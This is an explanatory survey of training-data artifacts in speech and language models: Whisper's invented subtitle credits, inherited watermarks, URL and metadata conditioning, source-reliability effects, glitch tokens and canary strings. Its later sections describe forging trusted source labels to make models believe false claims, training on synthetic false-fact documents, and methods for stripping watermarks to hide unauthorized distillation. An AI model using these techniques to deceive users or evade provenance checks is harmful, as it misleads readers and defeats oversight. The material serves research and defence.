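Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech, such as animal noises, traffic and silence. Most were YouTube clips from AudioSet, whose labels the researchers used to exclude speech, singing and music. The correct transcript for every file was blank, but Whisper wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 of them (40.3%).

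The paper also gives a percentage for each common phrase, and these are easy to misread. They are shares of the 121,378 transcripts that contained text, not of all the files. The last column here converts them:

| Output | Share of transcripts with text | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76% | 10.0% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32% | 4.2% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.58% | 1.0% |
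| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.46% | 0.2% |
| "hello everyone welcome to my channel" | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The Amara credit appeared in about 560 files. The output was repetitive, with ten words and phrases making up just over half of it.

Another of the team's experiments supports the idea that Whisper falls back on frequent text. They added either silence or other sounds before or after speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Whisper invented text at similar rates, 17.1% with silence and 21.1% with sounds. But the invented text included a phrase from the researchers' list of common inventions in 67.5% of the cases with silence, compared with 21.6% of the cases with sounds. Unlike silence, a sound such as a dog barking can be transcribed, for example as "woof".

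The 40.3% figure for Whisper depends on the length of the clips. When the researchers cut or repeated 200 sounds to different lengths, the model wrote text for 52.1% of the clips at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. The rate also depends on what counts as text. Zolkepli tested 42 clips of quiet background noise and found words in 61.9% of the transcripts, but every transcript contained at least a punctuation mark.

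Whisper's own safeguard also affects how often it produces text for clips without speech. The decoder estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and the standard software can discard the transcript when this probability is above 0.6. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) found that large-v3, with this safeguard on, produced text for 21.35% of clips from FSD50K, a public sound collection. Zolkepli used a simpler setup and got words for 89.9% of a different selection of clips from the same collection.

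Invented text is much rarer when people are talking. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 speech clips, including some from people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence.

### How strong is the link to subtitles?

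OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so the claim that these phrases come from scraped subtitles is an inference. The most common outputs are weak evidence for it. People say "thank you" in all kinds of recordings, and presenters do say "thanks for watching", so Whisper could have learned both from accurate transcripts.

The credits are rarer but much better evidence of training on written subtitles. Amara is a platform where volunteers subtitle videos. Hardly anyone reads Amara's credit aloud, so it almost certainly entered the training data as text. Barański and colleagues also found "subtitles by steamteamextra" and a transcriber's name.

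Similar text appears in other languages. Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, used Whisper to transcribe 16 mock clinical interviews. At the end of one transcript, Whisper added "Untertitel von" ("subtitles by") and the name of a real person. Zolkepli's list of commonly invented phrases includes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

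It is less certain how the credits led to this behavior. The simplest explanation is the timestamp problem described earlier, which pairs credits with closing music or silence. But a decoder might also produce a credit over uninformative audio just because that credit was common in its training data. Researchers could test these explanations by training three versions of an open model such as OLMoASR, one with the credits, one without them, and one with the credits moved to clips that contain speech. If pairing with silence is the cause, the third version should produce few credits over silence.

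### Stopping the invented text

The obvious fix is to delete known phrases from the transcript. Barański and colleagues deleted repeated text and phrases on a list of common inventions. On speech with other sounds before or after it, this lowered Whisper's word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%. The rate can exceed 100% because every invented word counts as an error. The deletions also reduced the measured rate of invented text to zero, but that was guaranteed because the researchers detected inventions by looking for repetition and for phrases on the same list, so word error rate is a better measure.

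It worked better to first run a voice activity detector, a separate program that cuts out the parts without speech before Whisper receives the audio. The best detector lowered the error rate to 8.0%, and adding the deletions lowered it to 6.5%. Another drawback of a phrase list is that people sometimes say the phrases on it, so deleting them can remove real speech.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead changed Whisper's internal calculations without retraining it. They took clips without speech and compared the decoder's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) when it wrote text with those when it correctly wrote nothing. From the differences they extracted a few main directions. For a single direction b of length 1, the method replaces the activations h with

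h′ = h − α(h · b)b

where α sets the strength. At α = 1, this removes everything that points along b. The change raises Whisper's own estimate that a clip contains no speech, so the standard safeguard discards more of the invented transcripts. In the "gated" version, the method makes this change only if the original estimate is at least 0.05 (for large-v3), which spares most real speech.

Across three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections, the average share of clips with invented text fell from 31.31% to 3.74% with the gated version and 2.44% with the change always on. These are the results for large-v3, with the last two columns measured on clear recordings of people reading aloud:

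| Method | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate | Speech clips discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Whisper | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Phrase list | 44.1% | – | – |
| Voice activity detector (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated change | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Change always on | 0.85% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The voice activity detector looks like the better choice wherever a developer can add one. It allowed slightly more invented text than the gated change but discarded no speech and had less than half the word error rate. The comparison puts the phrase list at an unfair disadvantage, because the researchers built their own from a small set of clips instead of using Barański's.

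Retraining can also make Whisper invent less text when no one is speaking, but it may cause it to miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained on many clips without speech. It produced words for only 16.7% of quiet clips. But when someone said one of the commonly invented phrases, it transcribed the phrase only 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for standard large-v3.

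To solve this, Zolkepli trained on clips without speech, with blank transcripts, and on clips of a synthetic voice saying phrases such as "thank you for watching", with correct transcripts. Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented text on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32.

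The best model wrote words for one of the 42 quiet clips (2.4%). It still did so for 47.8% of 4,421 real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%. The model recognized 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Its word error rate in English rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

Other models may also produce Whisper's invented phrases, because developers train them on its transcripts. Developers usually filter these phrases out first. Zolkepli argues that this removes the examples that could have taught the new model to output nothing, so the new model has the same problem. The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test the models it concerns.

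### Invisible watermarks in machine-written text

A filter can search for a subtitle credit, but some marks in machine-written text are invisible to anyone without a secret key. In the best-known method, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, the language model uses the key and the preceding token to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before it writes each token. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount δ. If "big" is green, "large" is red and both would otherwise have a probability of 50%, then δ = 2 raises the probability of "big" to

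e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

The lists change with every preceding token, so "big" may be red in the next sentence and a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green each time, and G of the T tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.25, an ordinary 200-token text would have about 50 green tokens. A text with 90 would have z ≈ 6.5, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten billion texts.

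A second model trained on watermarked text can learn the same token preferences. It is trained to predict the next token, and the "green" tokens that the watermark favors after each preceding token appear more often than they would in ordinary text. The model can learn this pattern without the key or any indication that the text is watermarked.

The inherited trace is usually much weaker than the original. If the second model chose green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%, a test would need about 34,000 tokens to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵, a result that a model without the trace would give once in 100,000 tests. The tester must also avoid counting repeated phrases as independent evidence.

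In their 2024 paper *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested whether a language model inherits a watermark from its training text. They fine-tuned one model on instructions and answers from a second, watermarked model. A tester with access to the fine-tuned model's weights could detect traces of the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Detection was easier when the watermark was more robust and when watermarked text made up more of the training data.

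Sander and other colleagues used the effect in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025). They had a watermarked model reword the questions of standard tests, then trained models with 1 billion parameters on data that included the reworded questions. When this training raised a model's score on one test by 5 percentage points, they could detect the watermark's trace with a p-value of about 10⁻³. A test's publisher could check this way whether a model had trained on its questions.

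The trace is less useful against someone who wants to hide it. Gu, Li and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a model can learn to write watermarked text but can lose the ability if it is later trained on ordinary text. In 2025, Pan, Liu and colleagues removed the inherited watermark deliberately in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* One method reworded the training text specifically to remove its watermark, and the other counteracted the learned preferences as the second model wrote. The second method also preserved most of what the model had learned from the watermarked text. A model may therefore have trained on watermarked text even if no trace is found, though finding one is good evidence that it did.

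## Web addresses and source labels in language-model training

Metadata conditioning means training a language model on documents that each begin with a label, such as a web address, a topic or a quality score. Pipelines usually store a page's address separately from its text, but some developers add it to the top of the text because it is good evidence of what kind of text follows. Developers add these labels deliberately, but an author's name in a code header can work as a label by accident.

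### What a label changes in the prediction

Without labels, a language model has to infer the source of a text from the text itself. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write its prediction as an average over the possible sources s:

P(next token | text so far) = Σₛ P(next token | text so far, s) × P(s | text so far)

With a source label s, the model can learn P(next token | text so far, s) directly for each source instead of averaging across sources. Multiplying these probabilities over all tokens gives P(document | s), the probability of the document given its label.

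Suppose that an encyclopedia and a humor forum both contain sentences that begin "The Moon is made of", and that 40% of these sentences come from the encyclopedia. The probabilities of the next word might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Label | "rock" | "cheese" |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 80% | 1% |
| Humor forum | 10% | 60% |
| None | 38% | 36% |

The last row is the weighted average. For "rock", it is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38%. If the page is from the encyclopedia and the next word is "rock", the label lowers the loss on that word (−log P) from 0.97 to 0.22.

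The label matters less when the model has more preceding text. If the preceding sentences are in a style 30 times as common in the encyclopedia as on the forum, the odds of "encyclopedia" rise from 40:60 to 20:1. The unlabeled model would then give "rock" a probability of about 77%, close to the 80% it would give with the label.

### MeCo

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MeCo, short for metadata conditioning then cooldown. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a label giving its web domain, such as Wikipedia's. The loss excludes the label's tokens, because training the model to predict them slightly lowered its test scores. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents have no labels.

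The cooldown prepares the model for ordinary use, in which prompts don't start with a web address. The team trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text, then gave them ten standard tests without addresses. The average score was 55.7 with ordinary training, 56.7 with MeCo, and only 50.3 with addresses throughout training. Mixing the unlabeled 10% evenly into the rest gave 56.4, so having some unlabeled documents mattered much more than when they appeared.

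An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo achieved the same average with a third less data. Scores rise slowly as data increases, so this large saving corresponds to a gain of only one point. The gain was uneven, with accuracy rising by 5.2 points on a test of elementary science and falling by 1.6 points on one about social situations. MeCo also raised the average for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and for models trained on two other web datasets. Each result comes from a single training run, although the researchers expect repeat runs to differ little.

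An address at the start of a prompt can also steer the finished model, even after the cooldown. These are results from three of the tests, with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Address in the prompt | Science (ARC-Easy) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Science (OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts | 66.7% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
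| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The address does not have to be real. Gao's team invented one for each of the ten tests, such as a site called "factquizmaster", without trying alternatives. The invented addresses raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but the ordinary model's only from 55.7 to 55.8. Wikipedia's address made both models' text less toxic, with a larger effect on the MeCo model.

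The invented addresses must have steered the model through the words in their names, because its training data had no documents from those sites. When the researchers replaced every domain with a random string, the average was still 56.7, so the gain in training efficiency doesn't depend on recognizable words. Labels apparently help the model learn by showing which documents belong together.

Developers have since used similar labels in a much larger model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that each of the model's training examples began with its content type, language, domain and source. The model initially learned to predict these labels too, but its developers later excluded them from the loss.

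### Which labels help

Gao's team found that the full address worked about as well as the domain alone. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They labeled 90% of the documents with a full address, a whole-number quality score, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Only the full address made training more efficient. Models trained with it needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion.

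This result applies to prompts that contained five solved examples, where the final averages were 47.8 with addresses and 46.7 without. When the prompts had no examples, the averages were 46.9 with addresses and 46.7 without. The team also tried MeCo's schedule and got 46.7 with examples, no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may explain why they could not reproduce MeCo's gain.

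Labels that did not make training more efficient could still steer the model. Fan and colleagues calculated the score of each possible next token with and without a label, then exaggerated the difference:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary prompting with a label, and a larger γ strengthens the label's influence. Topic and format labels worked well for this and are easier for people to understand than web addresses.

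Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) later found in *Beyond URLs* that other labels also make training more efficient if they are detailed enough. They used two-digit quality scores instead of single digits, and had a language model describe each document's topic and format freely instead of choosing from a list. Training with the detailed quality scores took 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, and training with the detailed topics took 80 billion.

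The table gives average scores from the two sets of experiments. The tests and data differ between the sets, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Label before each document | Gao and colleagues, 10 tests | *Beyond URLs*, 9 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| Domain only | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| Ending of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 | – |
| Detailed topic | 56.6 | 47.3 |
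| One of 576 topic and format combinations | – | 46.7 |
| Two-digit quality score | – | 47.3 |
| One-digit quality score | – | 46.6 |
| The same five blank tokens every time | – | 47.1 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies disappears when the labels are sorted by level of detail. Gao's topic labels were short free-form phrases, such as "technology leader biography", and helped about as much as domain names. The least specific label in that study, the ending of the domain name, helped least. The studies' results still conflict on whether the rest of the address helps beyond the domain name.

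The last row is harder to explain. The five blank tokens were the same for every document, so they carried no information about it, yet the score was almost as high as with domains. *Beyond URLs* found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with a document's quality, so the model may have used them to form its own labels. The result may also be noise. The paper averages three runs for each setup that beat ordinary training but apparently uses only one for ordinary training itself, so a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence.

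Training loss is also a poor guide to how much a label helps, because the end of an address often names the subject of the page and the model can lower its loss by copying those words. Using both the address and the detailed quality score sped up learning at first, but the model's final score was about the same as with no label.

### Why labels can harm answers to short prompts

Fan's finding that addresses helped only with longer prompts matches an experiment by Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars, which let them control what each label revealed. Every grammar had five levels of rules with two options each, making 2⁵ = 32 grammars. A label could reveal the choice at none, one, three or all five of the levels. Half of the training strings had labels.

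The researchers then gave each model the start of a string, without a label, and checked whether it completed the string grammatically:

| Levels revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

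The formula for unlabeled text explains the general pattern. To continue an unlabeled prompt, a model must infer which source the text probably comes from and predict how each source would continue it. Labels make it easier to learn how each source continues a text, but because they identify the source, the model is trained less on inferring it. This does little harm when a long prompt makes the source obvious, but with a short prompt the model infers the source poorly and may continue by the wrong rules. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed part of this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. After five symbols, the classifiers could identify the grammar for the model trained without labels, but they were close to chance for models trained with three or five levels revealed.

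All the models predicted the next symbol of unlabeled strings about equally well, even near the start, where the labels badly harmed completion. This is hard to explain, because poorer guesses about the grammar should have raised the loss there. The collapse to 0% may also exaggerate the problem for real text, where even a short question usually gives some hint of its subject and style.

### Choosing between answers that are right in different places

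A label can also help when the right answer depends on where the question comes from. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on news articles labeled with their address, country and continent. They asked the same question for two countries with different right answers and counted how often a model's preference switched correctly.

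Both the labeled and unlabeled models received the location in the prompt, which isolates the effect of training. At 1 billion parameters, the labeled model switched correctly in 7.8% of pairs and the unlabeled one in 6.0%. At 3 billion, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%, so model size mattered much more than labels.

The web address alone provided most of the benefit for predicting new articles, probably because it often includes a country code and the name of the outlet. Labels did not make up for missing data, though. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training set, predictions for news from that continent got worse with or without labels.

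### Do models learn which sources to rely on?

Labels might also affect how strongly a model learns the facts in a document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text described a limited set of people, and the model saw each of these facts 100 times. The other seven eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. This text was the junk data, because memorizing it would rarely help with later text.

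They measured how many bits of knowledge about the useful biographies the model stored per parameter. With 100 exposures to each fact, adding the junk reduced this amount by a factor of up to 20, but by only a factor of 2 when every useful biography started with a special token. With 300 exposures, the model stored a third as much as it did with no junk, and adding the token removed the loss entirely.

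Allen-Zhu and Li compare their token, which distinguished useful biographies from junk, to Wikipedia's domain name. They conclude that adding domains to all web text would help models find the domains rich in knowledge. This is an extrapolation, because their token perfectly separated just two kinds of text, which also differed in how often they were repeated. The model learned which documents were worth memorizing, but the experiment did not test whether it could learn which ones to believe, because neither kind was more truthful.

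Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing belief. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and wrote definitions that linked each alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. The experiment had two stages:

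- In the first stage, the model trained on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with definitions that had the reliable tag (xyz was a queen) and always contradicted those with the unreliable tag.
- In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, but no questions or answers showed which were correct.

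When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model was more likely to answer in line with definitions that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when they asked for the person's name. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned which tag was reliable in the first stage. In a 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov compares this to a model learning more from a Wikipedia page than from a 4chan post that makes the same kind of statement.

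The effect depended on how well the tags predicted whether a definition agreed with the training answers. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When each was right 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. On the direct question about names, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the main effect in several model families, but only with toy data, and they have no conclusive explanation for it.

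Credentials in more natural text seem to matter less. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that assert false facts. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had no strong effect on whether the models adopted those facts. Consistency between documents and direct statements of the false fact mattered more. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect of the training on some tests.

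These results are compatible because Krasheninnikov's models saw thousands of examples in which a single tag showed whether a definition was useful, while a model has no such examples for an invented professor in a web document. Training on real web addresses might provide them, since the same domain appears on many pages. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark on which language models had difficulty judging the reliability of sources, suggests this kind of training as a remedy but does not test it.

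### Changing only the stated source

A stated source can also influence how a finished model judges a text in its prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Khan et al., 2026) found that language models systematically prefer some named sources of information over others, and that the wording affects these preferences. Learn2Discern, another 2026 study, presents altered answers as coming from real news sites with known reliability ratings. This can distinguish a model that misjudges a site's reliability from one that judges it correctly but doesn't use that judgment.

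*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that large vision-language models also associate news brands with different levels of credibility, which affects their judgments. These associations correlate with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose ratings are disputed. The study covers only eight outlets and mostly English material.

Other experiments leave the source unnamed and change only its stated reliability. This makes it possible to calculate how much the source should matter. Suppose that a question has four options and the source is right with probability r, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. Compared with any other option, the odds of the option it names should change by a factor of

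r / [(1 − r) / 3] = 3r / (1 − r)

The factor is 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 1 for a source that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing. At 0% the factor is zero, so the model should rule out the named option.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen, two families of open models, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Both moved toward the answer attributed to a source even when the prompt put that source's accuracy at 25% or 0%. They moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. Merely mentioning an answer seems to make the models more likely to choose it, regardless of what the prompt adds about its source.

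In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the source always gave a wrong answer. As its stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, Gemma's rate of following it rose from 1.3% to 58.6% and Claude's from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate changed little.

Following such a source can be reasonable. If a model assigns the right answer 18 times the probability of the wrong one, it should still switch to the wrong answer when a source with 90% reliability supports it, because 27 / 18 = 1.5. However, the prompt is the model's only evidence of that reliability.

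### Forging a label

Anyone who can write the label could exploit this preference by putting a false claim under a trusted outlet's name to make it more convincing, or a true claim under a distrusted outlet's name to make a model dismiss it. The strength of the evidence depends on where the forger places the label.

Experiments have shown that source labels in a prompt can change a model's answers. Gao's invented addresses improved a model's answers, and 4chan's address made them worse. Gemma changed many of its answers when it was shown wrong ones attributed to a "90% reliable" source, a label that was in effect a forged credential. These were controlled tests, with no attacker trying to deceive a deployed system. *Brand-as-Memory* measures the underlying preference for news brands in pictures and describes how someone could use it to promote or suppress content.

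The closest evidence on labels in training data is Krasheninnikov's finding that models learned false definitions more strongly when those definitions had the reliable tag. Applying this finding to the web takes further argument. A crawler records the address it downloaded a page from, so writing "Wikipedia" at the top of a page would not change the address label. To get a trusted label, an attacker would have to publish on the trusted domain, for example by editing an open encyclopedia. A byline is much easier to fake, but *Believe It or Not* suggests that a fake one would have little effect on what a model learns.

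Castillo and colleagues note that even without a label, a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make a model continue as if the text came from there. To prevent this, they give the model a separate channel for descriptions of the text it should write. The model reads these descriptions as it writes, but text in the prompt cannot directly alter them. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models.

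The channel carries features such as topic and style, so the experiment does not test forged sources in particular. The protection also depends on someone setting the channel. Otherwise the model fills it with predictions from the preceding text, and whoever wrote that text can influence those predictions.

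## Usernames, boilerplate and formatting that trigger odd behavior in language models

Some strings of text change a language model's behavior even though nobody meant them as labels. Examples include Reddit usernames, a chatbot's stock phrases and rows of hyphens. In some cases the model was trained too little on the string, and in others the training data linked it too consistently to something else.

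### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, when users asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found many such strings, now called glitch tokens, in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand it had failed on. ChatGPT failed on 374 of these. About 241 were mostly word fragments that the model completed, for example by turning "bsite" into "website". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. The older model replied "You're a jerk", responded that it couldn't hear the question or spelled out unrelated words.

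The usual explanation is a mismatch between two datasets. Developers use the first to build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In the most common method, byte-pair encoding, the tokenizer starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges a frequent neighboring pair into a new token. A username that appears often in this dataset can get its own token. Developers then train the language model, often on data that they have filtered differently. If the username hardly appears there, the model never learns what to do with its token.

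Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found SolidGoldMagikarp and several other glitch tokens on a leaderboard for r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count, one number per comment. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces " davidjl" to another member, davidjl123. Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that davidjl123 had 163,477 posts there and that GPT-4 misread the string as "jndl" or "JDL".

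One commenter inferred that OpenAI had filtered the counting comments out before training, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Another noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames as numbers, for instance repeating " TheNitromeFan" as "182". This suggests that the model had seen at least some of the counting threads.

A token can also be rare because the tokenizer usually uses a longer token that contains it. Byte-pair encoding had to create " TheNitrome" before it could create " TheNitromeFan", but the shorter string seldom appears alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked an OpenAI model about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered sensibly, but when they deleted a space and produced the token "TheNitrome", it wrote about curry.

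### Finding glitch tokens in the weights

Asking a model to repeat its whole vocabulary is slow, so Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, first look for signs of missing training in the weights. A language model has an input vector for each token, which represents the token when it appears in the text, and an output vector, which helps determine how likely the token is to come next. Let h be the model's internal state and p the probability it gives to some token. Each training step moves that token's output vector in the direction

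(y − p)h

where y is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, the bracket is always negative, so training only pushes the vector away from h. All unused tokens receive similar pushes and end up with similar vectors. Most vocabularies include some entries that are known to be unused, so a researcher can average their output vectors and rank every other token by its similarity to the average.

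A short input vector is a second clue that a token was rare or absent in the training text. The vector gets a training signal only when its token appears, but many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If each step removed one part in 100,000, an unused token's vector would have 37% of its original length after 100,000 steps. This clue is unreliable in models that use the same vectors for input and output or that exempt these vectors from weight decay.

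Land and Bartolo prompted the model with the tokens they most suspected of being under-trained, to confirm that it could not repeat them. They found that under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used vector lengths in an open OpenAI model to study its training data, and concluded that the company had trained on phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that many other factors affect vector length.

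Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write when it has to repeat them. They measure this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ P(next token) log P(next token)

H is near zero when the model is confident and large when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Starting from one token, the method uses the slope of H to estimate which of that token's 32 nearest neighbors have the highest H. It then tests the top eight and continues from the one with the highest measured H. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it tested were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found.

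### Counting and repairing them

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates, from 12% to 20% of the vocabulary in ten models. They count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Many of these failures probably reflect the model's general ability rather than a lack of training on the token. Two Llama 3.1 models with the same vocabulary had 22,026 glitch tokens at 8 billion parameters and 15,878 at 70 billion. Failures to repeat a token alone still gave rates of 7% to 10%, so these figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's.

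Such failures can still affect ordinary users. When Tang's team wrote "fort awesome" as two words, one model correctly described an icon library. When they wrote it as one word, which is a single token, the model described a game about building forts.

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token gives the model familiar pieces instead, but it can also break normal tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this fixed 37% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, raising the overall glitch rate from 17.2% to 18.9%. Normal tokens can break because the tokenizer builds some of them from bad ones. In another model, deleting "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure".

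GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens in the tokenizer's output without changing the tokenizer itself. For each glitch token, it tests several ways to spell the same string with normal tokens and stores the one that works best. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens, compared with 24.6% to 70.7% for three earlier repairs that change the model's weights or activations. It cannot break normal tokens because it never replaces them.

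GlitchPatch raised accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens from 45.2% to 67.8% on tasks such as copying a string or completing a name in code. Developers have to rebuild its replacement table whenever the model or tokenizer changes. This took up to about two hours on eight GPUs.

### Models that name the wrong developer

A chatbot's stock phrases can cause odd behavior because they are too common in training data, whereas glitch tokens are too rare. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people posted huge numbers of its answers online, many with phrases such as "as a language model trained by OpenAI". A model trained on these pages learns that "OpenAI" is the most likely ending for such a sentence. The pages may hardly mention the model's own developer, because people wrote them before the model existed.

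Developers usually correct this with further training on questions about the model's identity. The old phrase can still come back in situations this training did not cover, such as a refusal or a question in another language. In December 2023, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT output in its web data.

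*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) tested 27 language models and found that seven (25.9%) confused their identity with another model's. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek V3, from a Chinese lab, had called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers a researcher collected.

Some developers deliberately train on another model's answers. Stanford researchers made Alpaca in 2023 by fine-tuning a Llama model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. When a model gives the wrong name, that does not show whether its developer trained on another model's answers deliberately or scraped them by accident, because both can put the same sentences into the training data. In the *Spartacus* study, the confused models' answers were not especially similar to those of the models they named, so the researchers attributed the confusion to hallucination rather than copying. An inherited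 watermark, described earlier, would be better evidence that a model was trained on another's output, but it would not show how the developer obtained the text.

### Benchmark canary strings

Benchmark authors sometimes add a canary string, a long random identifier, to every file of a test. Developers can then find the files and exclude them from training, and outsiders can check whether they did. The best-known canary is BIG-bench's, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests published in 2022. The identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A model that outputs it without seeing it in the prompt or searching the web must have trained on text that contains it.

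OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data, and a user later got the base version of GPT-4 to recite the canary. Reciting a canary does not by itself prove that a model has seen the test questions, because the string also appears in discussions of the benchmark and in unrelated posts whose authors want them kept out of training data. Failure to recite it is even weaker evidence that a model has not seen the questions, because a model may not memorize a string it has seen only a few times, and copies of the questions often circulate without the canary.

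### Author names in code

An author's name at the top of a program can work like the source labels described earlier if some programmers' public code is safer than others'. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested the original GitHub Copilot, an AI system that completes code, and found security weaknesses in about 40% of 1,689 programs. In one database task, Copilot wrote vulnerable code less often when the prompt named a prominent Python developer as the file's author than when it named the paper's lead author.

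The test used only 25 completions of each version. At a true rate of 40%, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or about 10 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The model behind that version of Copilot was also retired long ago.

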